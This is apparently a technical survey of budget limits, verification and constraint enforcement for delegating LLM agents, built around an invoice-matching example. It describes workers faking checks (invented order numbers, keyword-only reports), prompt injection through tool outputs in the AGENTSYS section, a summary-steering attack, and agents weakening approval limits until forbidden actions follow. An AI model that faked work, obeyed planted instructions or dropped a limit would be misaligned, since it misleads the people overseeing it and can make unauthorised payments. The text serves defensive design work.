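Talluri and colleagues built their budget rule into a system for writing software. Each contract limits iterations (passes through the agent's loop, each with a call to the model), tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. Before the first model call, a program checks the graph of planned workers once and rejects any plan in which a supervisor has allocated more than its budget allows. The computation this takes grows in proportion to the number of workers and links between them.

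The check can run that early because fixed rules determine how workers are arranged in this system and presets supply the limits. When a model decides the split, as in the invoice task, the check can run only after the model has drafted the sub-contracts, and by then the model has used part of c.

Their worked example has a parent with three workers:

| | Parent | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Workers' total | Left for the parent |
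|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 100 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 160,000 | 340,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 120 | 30 | 60 | 210 | 90 |
| Retries | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The example passes a test that compares only the workers' total with the parent's limits. Under the full rule, the parent has 340,000 tokens left but no iterations in which to use them. That would be fine if the parent were ordinary code that starts the workers and collects their results, but a parent that is itself a model could not read any results. Cutting the workers' total to 27 iterations, 90 calls and 4 retries would leave the parent 3 iterations, 10 calls and 1 retry.

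Under the theorem built on this check, if every supervisor satisfies the full rule, total use across the whole tree stays within the root's budget, however often workers fail and retry. Talluri and colleagues assume that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget, that every search through the code ends within a set depth (so that no agent runs forever), and that an agent chooses among finitely many actions at each step.

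The first assumption fails for language models, which can give answers of different lengths to the same prompt. With random costs, the theorem guarantees only that the average total stays within the budget. Talluri and colleagues sketch a further bound for single runs. For 50 iterations of at most 6,000 tokens each, with a budget of 100,000 tokens that holds on average, the chance of using twice the budget is below about 1 in 67,000. For going 10% over, the bound is too weak to be of much use, since it shows only that the chance is at most 89%.

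### What Ye and Tan measured

Ye and Tan tested their contracts with real models. In the experiment behind their best-known figure, a coder agent wrote Python and a reviewer agent ran it against tests, then approved it or sent it back. The two agents attempted each of 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six model calls, and their prompts stated the remaining budget. Without it, they had up to six rounds and no token limit.

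| Average per problem | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90%, but the token budget can't have stopped any of these runs. The variance of token use with a contract was 10.1 million, and a single run reaching the 50,000-token budget would have pushed it above 30 million. The reduction must have come from the prompts and the limits on rounds and calls.

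The experiment can't separate the effect of the lower cap on rounds from that of the rest of the contract. Model calls fell by half, which would have cut token use by 50% if tokens per call had stayed the same. The rest of the saving came from smaller calls, which averaged about 770 tokens instead of 3,800. The budget prompts may have made the agents briefer. The lower cap on rounds probably also reduced tokens per call, because later rounds usually include the text of earlier ones. Without a contract, the standard deviation of token use was more than twice the average, so a few very long runs account for much of the difference. Giving both groups the same three-round cap would have shown how much the rest of the contract adds.

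With a contract, the agents solved 37 of 70 problems instead of 42. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of that size. Another experiment shows more directly that a tight budget can lower the success rate. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%, and the same model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%. In the 30-second setting, 26% of attempts timed out, which would account for most of the failures.

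Ye and Tan tested conservation itself in a third experiment, which covered 50 research topics. The supervisor had 100,000 tokens to divide among three workers: a researcher, an analyser and a reporter. Ye and Tan report no violations, but in one of the 50 runs a worker with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

Both statements are true because a "violation" here means allocating more than the total budget. The software compared the sum of the workers' budgets with the total when the supervisor issued them, and the sum never exceeded it. This shows that the check works, but not that workers stay within their shares. The runs without contracts had no allocations to violate, so they provide no baseline for the zero. In the pool formula above, this worker would return minus 16,000 tokens. The recommended reserve of 10 to 15% would have held 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, too few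 to cover the overrun.

### The call that goes over

If the monitor checked the total after every action, as Ye and Tan describe, the worker was still under 40,000 tokens before its last action, and that action used more than 16,000. Any monitor that counts afterwards lets a worker start another call as long as some budget remains. If one call can use up to m tokens, a worker can end up almost m over its budget, and n agents can together end up almost n × m over. In the invoice task, for example, if a call can use up to 8,000 tokens, the supervisor and its four workers could together exceed the officer's 300,000 by almost 40,000.

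The loop that Talluri and colleagues publish also counts tool calls only after making them. It checks whether the worker has used up its limits, calls the model, carries out every tool call in its reply, and then adds those calls to the count. A worker with one tool call left can therefore make five if the reply contains five. Their proof needs each agent to stay within its own budget, which this loop doesn't guarantee.

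The remedy is to reserve the most tokens a call could use before making it. A program can count or estimate the tokens in the prompt, and the request to the model can cap the length of the answer, so the worst case is the prompt plus the cap. The monitor allows the call only if the remaining budget covers this amount, then deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest. A matcher that has used 55,000 of its 60,000 tokens can't start a call with a worst case of 8,000. It can shorten the prompt, ask for a shorter answer or stop, and if it stops, 5,000 tokens go unused.

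*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared reserving in advance with the limits in five common set-ups, using a task that makes agents retry repeatedly. Three of the set-ups counted steps and two added up spending after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, and reserving in advance never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was turned off, so they amount to little more than one observation for each method. Khan therefore ran another 160 sessions of the reserving method at several levels of randomness, and none went over.

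Reserving enough money for the worst case leaves some of it unused. Khan's default estimate sets aside four to six times what a call actually costs. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a five-cent cap, the system completed 22 and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls reduces the typical excess to about twice the real cost. Exact token counts nearly eliminate the excess but add 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call, or one to two minutes for a job with 60 model calls.

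The guarantee also depends on the provider keeping prices fixed during the job, reporting usage honestly, and charging only for what the cap on the answer covers. Khan excludes reasoning models because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap doesn't limit. For these models, the provider's own limit on reasoning has to be the main control, and a designer should check which tokens each cap includes.

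### Several workers, one balance

Even with reservations, workers can still overspend a shared budget if two of them can check the balance at the same moment. Khan reproduced this problem with three workers that shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each made one call that cost 23 units and could have cost up to 31. In the simplest version, each worker checked the balance, made its call and then recorded the cost. In all 30 runs, all three saw a balance of 60 units before any of them recorded a cost, and together they spent 69.

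| Arrangement | Budget | Workers that ran | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, check first and record later | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance, check and reserve in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Separate thirds | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate thirds | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the second arrangement, a lock lets only one worker at a time check the balance and reserve from it. The first worker reserves 31 units, and the remaining 29 are too few for the second. If the second had waited for the first to finish, 37 units would have been available, enough for it to run. Queuing workers can therefore get more work done from a shared balance than refusing them immediately.

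Separate shares remove the race because no worker can draw on another's share, but they can leave the budget unused. A third of 60 units is 20, less than the worst case of a single call, so no worker ran. With a budget of 100 units, all of them ran.

Khan's library, written in Rust, makes the precaution hard to forget. Splitting a budget uses up the original, so a program that gives the same budget to two workers doesn't compile. A correctly locked counter in Python kept to the limit just as well.

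All of this assumes that the workers' requests reach the same program. When several services have to enforce one limit, they cannot do it just by verifying the signature on a credential that states the budget. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft written as a proposal for an internet standard, explains why, using a credential that allows an agent to spend $2,500 on purchases. The signature stays valid after the agent has spent the money, so three services that check only the signature could each approve $2,500. A macaroon with a spending condition would have the same problem unless the condition required fresh proof from a service that keeps the accounts.

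Schrock therefore pairs the credential with a central ledger and three steps:

1. Reserve. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that the amount is no more than total − consumed − reserved and adds it to the reserved sum. It also refuses any operation number it has seen before.
2. Execute. The service makes the purchase.
3. Commit. The ledger moves the amount from reserved to consumed.

Committing a reservation always charges the full amount. That suits a purchase with a known price, but after a model call the system needs to return the unused part to the budget, as Khan's and Zhang's systems do.

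A worker's budget comes out of the same ledger as its supervisor's. The supervisor must reserve the amount from its own balance and commit it as delegated before the worker's credential can become active. Schrock requires a test in which at least three siblings request amounts that each fit within the balance but together exceed it, and only requests whose total fits may succeed. Schrock reports that the team's software passes tests of this kind, but nobody else has built the system yet and the prototype lacks several of the required fields.

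The ledger in Zhang's runtime counts every use against the worker and all the agents above it. A supervisor with 300,000 tokens could therefore give four workers 300,000 each, and total use would still stop at 300,000. But the matchers could use all of them and leave none for the drafter, which runs last. Allocations that add up to no more than the supervisor's budget protect the later workers, although they leave some of it unused.

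*AESP* (Wang, 2026) combines the two in a protocol for agents that make payments within limits signed by a person. A worker's limits come out of its supervisor's remaining budget, and the protocol also debits each of the worker's payments from the supervisor. Those debits have to draw on the money already set aside for the worker, or the supervisor would pay twice. The protocol sets a separate limit for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with a limit of 100 in each of two currencies can spend 100 of each. An officer who wants one overall limit would need a common unit.

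A shared ledger limits only the spending that goes through it. Schrock rules out any claim of a joint limit when two ledgers accept the same credential, because each could approve spending up to the full amount. The guarantee doesn't cover a worker at another company that keeps its own accounts.

### Retries and replacements

A budget that adds up at the start can still be overspent when something fails. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 projects, along with 47 related reports, such as requests for missing limits. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, and 11 involved workers spending in parallel. The groups are rough, since a second reader often sorted the entries differently. Khan also chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the figures don't show how common overspending is. In every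 case, a user had paid before anyone caught the problem.

Giving a retry a new allowance raises the total a task can use. Suppose Matcher B stalls after using 55,000 of its 60,000 tokens, and the supervisor starts a replacement from the same template with a fresh 60,000. That half of the matching can then use 115,000 tokens, and a second replacement would raise that to 170,000 or more. Each replacement looks correct on its own because its contract is identical to one that passed the check. Talluri and colleagues avoid this by drawing every retry from the same pool as the first attempt.

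Saved agents raise the same problem. Zhang's runtime can store a worker partway through its task and later start a copy from that point. The stored state includes a budget, but the supervisor may have used those tokens for something else since then. The runtime therefore reserves the copy's budget from the tokens the current supervisor has left.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a failed attempt cost anything, for example when the connection breaks after the provider receives a request but before the answer arrives. All three ledger designs treat the money as spent unless they can show that the action never started. Schrock's design charges the full reservation, Zhang's charges the maximum if there is no better measurement, and Wang's keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send the payment. A run of bad connections can therefore use up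 a budget without producing any work. For payments, releasing the money would be worse, since the agent might pay the same invoice twice.

Under these rules, Matcher B's replacement can use only the tokens and time that remain. Matcher B returns 5,000 tokens, and if the supervisor has spent 10,000 of its 45,000, the pool holds 40,000. Redoing all 20 invoices at the planned 3,000 tokens each would take 60,000. If Matcher B saved 12 finished rows before it stalled, the other eight need about 24,000 tokens and four of the five spare minutes, so the job can still finish within the officer's limits.

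## The case for delegating only checkable work

Matcher B's replacement can skip the 12 saved rows only if somebody can tell that they are right. A budget ledger can't show this, because a matcher that invents 12 order numbers may spend as many tokens as one that looks them up. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule of "contract-first decomposition", a supervisor may delegate part of a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the supervisor keeps splitting that part until the available checks, such as automated tests or formal proofs, can verify each piece.

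The main argument for delegating only checkable work is that a supervisor usually can't see how a worker reached its answer, but checking the result catches an error whatever its cause. Without seeing the worker's reasoning, the supervisor can't tell whether a wrong answer came from incompetence or malice, and models are often confident when wrong. Workers also tend to carry out any request that doesn't trip a safety filter, so a misunderstanding can pass down a long chain without anyone questioning it.

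They list four ways to check a worker's output. The supervisor can inspect the result itself or pay an outside auditor. The worker can supply a cryptographic proof that a certain program ran correctly on a certain input. Several agents can do the same work, with rewards for those who agree with the majority. Matching invoices suits direct inspection, since a program can look up each order number and compare the amounts. A cryptographic proof would help less, because it could show that the model ran as claimed but not that it read the invoice correctly.

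Some requests lose part of their meaning when they are split into checkable tasks. If the officer asked the agents to look out for anything suspicious, the supervisor could turn this into checks for duplicates, round amounts and changed bank details. The result of each check can be verified, but none of them would catch a new kind of fraud.

### Terms agreed in advance

Tomašev and colleagues also want both sides to agree on monitoring before work starts, including how often the worker reports and whether the supervisor sees its raw records or only a summary. A matcher's contract might require it to save its rows after every fourth invoice. Without such a term, Matcher B would have had nothing to pass on when it stalled. The contract can also name a backup worker that takes over automatically if the first one misses a checkpoint.

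They want contracts to protect the worker too, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. Compensation makes sense if the worker is a person or belongs to another company, but it serves no purpose for Matcher A.

A supervisor may need to reopen a contract because the user changes the task, a tool goes down or a more urgent job arrives. It may also need to do so because a worker runs slowly, needs more money, fails a check or stops answering. The right response depends mostly on whether the damage can be undone. The supervisor can reassign a reversible subtask automatically, but if critical, irreversible work fails, it should stop the job or refer it to a person. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a task could be passed repeatedly between barely qualified workers, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees for repeated reassignment.

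Revised contract terms have to pass the same tests as the original ones. Dividing the work well keeps the number of contracts that need revising small. If the officer lowers the flagging limit from €10,000 to €8,000 halfway through the job, only the checker needs a new contract, because the matchers return amounts and never apply the limit.

### What checking costs

Tomašev and colleagues concede that strong verification takes time and computing power. They worry that agents competing on price would skip it, and that safety could become a luxury good. They would require some checks for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions.

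They also accept that some tasks are too small to delegate. Negotiating, writing the contract, checking the result and the supervisor's own reasoning all add overhead, which can exceed the value of a short, predictable, low-stakes task. If writing a sub-contract takes 2,000 tokens and checking the result takes 1,000, a supervisor that could look up an order itself with 1,500 tokens would use twice as many by delegating, even before counting the worker's tokens.

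Checking results takes more work than picking good workers and trusting them, but even a verified score describes a worker's past results and can't show that today's 20 rows are right. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, compared ways of picking from ten simulated workers, three of which exaggerated their quality enough to claim the top scores. Picking the worker with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, against 0.68 for picking at random and 0.95 for using verified scores. The poor result for claims follows almost directly from the set-up, because an exaggerator won every time. In 36 variations on the number of exaggerators and how much they exaggerated, trusting claims was worse than picking at random in only 10, while verified scores did well throughout.

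### When promises add up

The whole may be wrong even if every part passes its check, a problem software engineers have worked on for decades. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. In a program, the caller's duty is a precondition, and the result it can then expect is a postcondition. These conditions settle who is at fault. If the supervisor gives a matcher 20 unreadable files, it has broken the precondition. If the files are readable but the matcher returns only 19 rows, the matcher has broken the postcondition.

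Meyer advises against having both sides test the same condition, because redundant tests add complexity, which creates more places for bugs. This advice depends on each side doing its part. *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes no assumptions about the worker. Its contract is a postcondition, and a checker the worker can't reach decides whether the result meets it. The checker is usually hand-written code, which can also have bugs, so someone has to measure its accuracy.

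Permissions and promises follow different rules. A monitor can test permissions for narrowing one worker at a time, but it has to look at all the promises together. If Q is the result the supervisor has promised and Qᵢ is what worker i promises, the split requires

Q₁ and Q₂ and … and Qₙ together imply Q.

A matcher doesn't need to promise a payment batch, as long as the rest of the plan turns its rows into one. The supervisor's own assembly work counts as one of the promises in that plan.

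A stricter rule applies when one worker replaces another. The replacement must accept every input the original accepted and deliver at least what the original promised. Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing gave the standard formal statement of this rule, called behavioural subtyping, in 1994. A substitute for Matcher B breaks the rule if it reads only invoices in euros and B's pile includes one in dollars, or if it leaves out the order numbers B promised. Meyer uses "subcontract" for a similar relation between an original routine and a new version of it, not for a contract covering one part of a job.

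Engineers who build cars and aircraft from many suppliers' parts use a more general form, the assume-guarantee contract. It states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. In a sound plan, every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from something the user has confirmed. For example, the checker assumes it will receive 40 correct rows, which follows from the two matchers' guarantees.

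Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, attribute much of the benefit of contracts to making people write down assumptions they would otherwise leave hidden. The invoice plan assumes that the company owes these suppliers nothing beyond the 40 invoices the agents see. The flagging rule covers everything the company owes a supplier, so if there are other unpaid bills from the same suppliers, the checker's totals will be too low. Once the contract states the assumption, somebody can ask the officer whether it is true.

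### The missing €12,000

The supervisor could try to save a step by having the matchers do the flagging. Each matcher would have to flag any supplier whose invoices in its own half total more than €10,000. Suppose one supplier has sent two invoices of €6,000, and each matcher receives one. Both matchers return 20 correct rows and, following their contracts exactly, raise no flag. The officer is therefore never told that the company owes this supplier €12,000.

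Contract-first decomposition alone would allow this plan, since a program can easily check whether each matcher flagged the right suppliers in its half. The failure shows up only when the matchers' promises are compared with what the officer wants. Let a and b be the amounts the company owes a supplier in the two halves. The matchers promise a flag if a > 10,000 or b > 10,000, but the officer wants one if a + b > 10,000. If a = b = 6,000, the officer wants a flag that neither matcher has promised.

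There are at least three ways to repair the plan:

| Repair | €6,000 in each half | €6,000 in one half only | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each matcher flags totals over €5,000 | Flag | False alarm | More false alarms as the number of matchers grows |
| One matcher gets all of a supplier's invoices | Flag | No flag | The supervisor must know the suppliers before it splits the pile |
| Matchers return suppliers and amounts, and the checker adds them up | Flag | No flag | Nobody can flag anything until both matchers finish |

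The first repair works because two amounts of at most €5,000 can't add up to more than €10,000. With ten matchers, the limit would have to fall to €1,000, and the officer would get a flag for nearly every supplier.

The invoice plan uses the third repair, which needs a joint check and a supplier code in each row. Without the code, a program that adds up amounts by name would treat "Nordlicht" and "Nordlicht GmbH" as two suppliers. Rows without a matching order also need an amount, since the company may still owe the money. The joint check requires that any supplier code whose amounts total more than €10,000 across all 40 rows appear among the flags. Ordinary software can run this check without calling a model.

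The missing promise can be calculated if the contracts are written in a formal notation. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes an operation that takes the contract for a whole system and the contracts of its existing parts, and computes the least demanding contract that would complete the system. For the two matchers, that contract would include the joint check. Engineers mostly find missing parts by judgement, though.

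### Workers that usually keep their promises

These rules assume that workers deliver what they promise, but a language model does so only most of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore attaches probabilities to contracts and divides limits into hard and soft. Breaking a hard limit once breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft limit if it recovers within k steps. To satisfy the contract, an agent must, with probability at least p, never break a hard limit during the session. It must also, with probability at least p, recover within k steps whenever the share of soft limits it meets falls below 1 − δ.

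Recovery makes long tasks look much safer. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a breach. If a repair mechanism fixes 95% of breaches, the chance that no breach goes unrepaired is at least 95%. However, the second figure includes runs in which breaches occurred and were repaired, and not every breach can be. A matcher can add a missing field to a row a moment later, but nobody can repair a payment made without approval that way, so the approval rule has to be hard.

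Bhardwaj also gives four conditions under which the contracts of two agents in a chain combine safely:

- The first agent's output has a type that the second accepts.
- The first agent's result, together with the rules for the handoff, guarantees what the second assumes.
- The second agent's contract forbids nothing that the first agent's contract allows.
- If the first agent has to recover from a problem, its result is still good enough for the second. A matcher that saves tokens by dropping five rows would break this condition.

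The third condition conflicts with least privilege. The invoice plan fails it because the matchers may call `read_invoices` and the checker may not. Bhardwaj's theorem therefore doesn't cover the plan, though the plan may still be safe, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The condition makes more sense for company-wide policies than for individual tool allowlists.

Small failure rates add up along a chain. With five agents that each keep their contracts 95% of the time and four handoffs that each work 98% of the time, Bhardwaj's bound for the whole chain is

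0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71.

Multiplying probabilities assumes that failures are independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption in 18,000 runs of a two-agent handoff. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which either did. Each agent failed in about 39% of runs, and both failed in about 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in only about 15%.

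When failures coincide, they spoil fewer runs of a chain in which every agent must succeed, so the product of the agents' success rates underestimates the chain's reliability. But coinciding failures also make agents less useful for checking each other. A checker that runs on the same model as the matchers will probably overlook many of the same errors. Switching the second agent to a different model made joint failures significantly less common, but choosing a model from a different company brought no significant further reduction.

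In Bhardwaj's own tests, which covered 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard limits ranged from 88% to 100%, and the recovery rate was as low as 17% for one model. A contract that only detects breaches still leaves some for others to deal with. The monitor also found between 5.2 and 6.8 soft breaches per session that agents without contracts missed, but this comparison means little because an agent without a contract has nothing to count breaches against.

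### What an output schema can check

The cheapest check on a worker's result is its output schema. A program can test a matcher's reply at several levels, and each level catches errors that the one before lets through:

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is structured data | A reply in prose | A reply with no rows |
| Every field is present and has the right type | A missing order number | A list of 19 rows |
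| The rows fit together | 19 rows, or invoice 7 listed twice | An order number that doesn't exist |
| The rows fit the company's order records | An invented order number, or a wrong order amount | An amount that isn't on the invoice |

A matcher that copied the amount from each order into its row would pass all four checks without reading any invoices. Someone would have to reread the invoices to catch this well-formed but false answer. Rereading all of them would double the work, and rereading a small sample can easily miss errors. If two of 20 rows are wrong and the supervisor rereads the invoices for five rows chosen at random, it misses both errors 55% of the time.

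Keyword tests are easier to fool. One sample contract in Prakash's protocol requires a summary to "include revenue figures". A program that looked for the word "revenue" would accept a summary saying that no revenue figures were available. A similar test might accept the checker's report if it contains the words "duplicates checked", but a model can write those words without calling `check_anomalies`, so the log of tool calls is better evidence. Retries make keyword tests even easier to fool. If the supervisor rejects a report and explains that the phrase is missing, the next version will probably contain it, whether or not the checker has done any more work.

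A schema can also push an honest worker into a false answer. If the field for whether an invoice agrees with its order allows only "yes" and "no", a matcher with a blurred scan has to guess. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a contract's acceptable outcomes to include qualified abstentions and referrals to someone else. A third value, "cannot tell", would let the matchers abstain. The supervisor then needs a limit on how many such rows it will accept, or a matcher could fulfil its contract by returning 20 of them.

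### Fixing the schema first

Schemas can also protect the supervisor from the text its workers read. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent names the fields and types it wants before it sees a tool's output. A temporary worker receives the raw output, fills in the fields and returns only those. Instructions planted in the output arrive too late to change what the main agent asked for, and the raw text never enters the main agent's context.

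The system has two further defences. Before the worker calls another tool that could have side effects, a second model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the answer is no, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the tool output, and the worker tries again.

Wen and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted attacks. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

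| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Isolation and schemas only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| The two further defences only | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Full system | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Isolation and schemas account for most of the protection, but on their own they reduced the share of completed tasks by about seven percentage points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the schemas from that of hiding the context. The full system made up the loss and finished less than one point ahead of the undefended agent, a difference too small to mean much on 97 tasks. It also used about four times as many tokens, 3.25 million against 0.82 million.

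The overall attack success rate is a plain average of the four task areas, so it doesn't show that banking, the area closest to the invoice task, was more vulnerable. When another model kept rewriting the planted text after each failed attempt, the average rose to 2.1%, but 6.9% of attacks in banking succeeded.

The check on returned data is also looser than the design suggests. The main agent accepts anything that parses as a JSON object and uses the schema mainly to guide the worker. One attack in the tests told the worker to add an extra field to its answer, which a check that rejected unknown fields would have caught. Such a check would still miss an instruction placed in an expected field, such as one for a person's name, which is another reason to use codes from a fixed list.

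Fixing the schema first also limits what a worker can report. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the right fields are hard to choose for exploratory tasks, but the problem can arise in routine ones too. A matcher might notice that an invoice asks for payment to a new bank account, a common sign of fraud, but have no field for reporting it. A free-text field would solve this but would also let planted instructions through. A yes-or-no field for "a person should look at this invoice" conveys the warning and leaves much less room for an attack.

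### Rejecting a breach or logging it

When a result fails a check, the supervisor has to decide what to do with it. Prakash's delegation contracts, which extend a protocol called LDP, include this choice. Under "fail closed", the supervisor's software rejects the result and reports an error of a stated type. Under "fail open", it accepts the result and logs the breach. In Prakash's example, a worker with a limit of 6,000 tokens uses 8,200 to write a summary. The contract is set to "fail closed", so the software reports a violation, but it attaches the summary and the supervisor can still decide to use it.

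Rejecting the summary doesn't bring the tokens back, and the software has to rely on the worker's own count of them. The software checks only the budget and the deadline, and no program evaluates the success criteria, which are free text. So a summary with the wrong revenue figures would pass under either policy if it was short and arrived on time.

Whether the supervisor should log a fault and continue or stop the work depends on how later workers will use the result. If a matcher delivers 20 correct rows a minute late, the supervisor can log the delay and continue, as long as later deadlines still hold. If the matcher delivers only 19 rows, the supervisor should reject the list and stop, because the checker would add up the wrong total and the error would reach the payment batch. Logging the fault would help only if somebody read the log before later workers used the result.

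Neither policy helps once the checker has emailed the wrong supplier, so actions like this have to be checked before they happen. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects any proposed action that breaks the contract and tracks duties the agent has yet to perform. If every refund requires a confirmation, for example, the duty stays open until the agent sends one. If the duty is still open at the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent, then marks the contract as failed if the confirmation still doesn't come.

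*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to submit each tool call with a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. A program checks the proof before allowing the call, so the agent can propose any call without breaking the contract. The guarantee depends on a formal model that covers everything that can happen while the call runs, including what outsiders do. It is fairly easy to express a limit on total payments in such a model, but not to express whether an email to a supplier is what the finance officer intended.

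## The case for checking against the original request

The original request is the best evidence of what the finance officer intended, but several agents may have rewritten it by the time a worker acts. The officer asks for a draft batch and forbids payment until a person has approved it. The supervisor might tell the drafter to "prepare the batch for payment, approval pending", and the drafter might tell a helper to "process the batch". Each message is a reasonable summary of the one before it, yet the last one omits the approval requirement.

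Supporters of checking every action against the original request expect this to happen whenever agents restate limits in their own words.

### How a requirement becomes a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual limits through a handoff. In each invented office task, one model read the full record and correctly identified a blocker, such as a missing security approval for sharing a file. A second model wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the original policy.

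When the handoff contained the blocker in its original form, the third model never chose a forbidden action. When the second model left the approval for the next agent to sort out, 76.7% of handoffs weakened or lost the blocker, and 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Repeated summarising damaged 97.2% of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 31.9% of runs. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

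These rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because Sun and colleagues deliberately put pressure on the second model and told the third that a caveat doesn't block an action. But the experiment does show that a limit can stop being binding even when the text still mentions its subject, so a search for the word "approval" would miss the change.

They then took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, and tried two remedies. Without a remedy, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Adding back the full blocker (the stop, the missing approval, who could give it and what to do meanwhile) reduced this to zero. Telling the third model to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6% but did not repair the handoffs, so any later agent that relied on them would face the same risk.

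Structured records can also become inaccurate. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a sales workflow in which several agents handled a discount request. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The approval-status error most often began in the customer database's status field, which ensures that a status is present but doesn't prevent an agent from entering the wrong one.

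### Five kinds of drift

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use "constraint drift" for any loss of a limit's practical force during a task. For a limit to keep its force, it must be available when an agent acts and tied to the authority the agent is using. A program or person must also be able to compare it with the action's effects and to reconstruct the decision later. Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of drift, which can overlap:

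| Kind | What goes wrong | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | A summary or stored note omits or blurs the limit | The supervisor's notes keep "draft the batch" but not "pay nothing before approval" |
| Authority drift | A permission widens as agents pass it on | Permission to email suppliers on file becomes permission to email anyone |
| Information-flow drift | Sensitive content crosses a message, memory or tool call | A bank account number ends up in a matcher's row |
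| Accountability drift | The records don't show why an action was permissible | The log contains an email but not the rule that allowed it |
| Utility-induced drift | Agents weaken the limit to finish the task | The checker skips a flag because it would delay the batch |

Memory drift can occur without delegation, for example when a system summarises a full context (compaction). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Outsiders can also cause this loss deliberately, and *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that steers the summary into omitting a legitimate rule.

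*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also found drift in agents working alone. It tested 13 models on 648 samples, each with one user and one session. The most common fault was collecting more data than the user had authorised, and more capable models did not reliably stay within their limits.

An agent can also inherit drift from another agent's work. In a simulated stock-trading task, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) found that recent models mostly kept to their goal, even under pressure. But the same models often drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A replacement for Matcher B should therefore probably receive Matcher B's finished rows and the original instructions, but not the full transcript.

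### Limits as signed state

Li and colleagues propose keeping safety-critical limits outside the conversation, in a design called Constraint State Governance. Governance software turns each rule c into a signed record,

ρ = Sign(k, H(c), pred, scope, priority, ttl, ν).

k identifies the rule, and H(c) is a short fingerprint of its original wording. pred is a test that a program can run, and scope is where the rule applies. The priority settles conflicts with other rules, ttl sets when the rule expires, and ν is its version number. For the officer's approval rule, pred could check that a person has approved this exact batch before `issue_payment` runs.

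The software also tracks roles, remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and cancelled permissions, and signs a fingerprint of the whole state. Before a critical action, it goes through these steps:

1. Confirm that the agent's request refers to the current state, so that an old summary can't authorise anything.
2. Work out what the action would read, change, delete or disclose, and compare this with the agent's delegated permissions.
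3. Check the data labels and budgets.
4. Run the test for every active rule and check that the agent has supplied the required evidence.
5. Carry out the action or block it, and record the decision in a log where each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before.

A drafter that wasn't given the approval rule still can't pay anyone, because the fourth step doesn't depend on the drafter's instructions. Li and colleagues argue that this holds if every critical action passes through the software, nobody can forge a signature, and the tests correctly represent the rules and the actions' effects.

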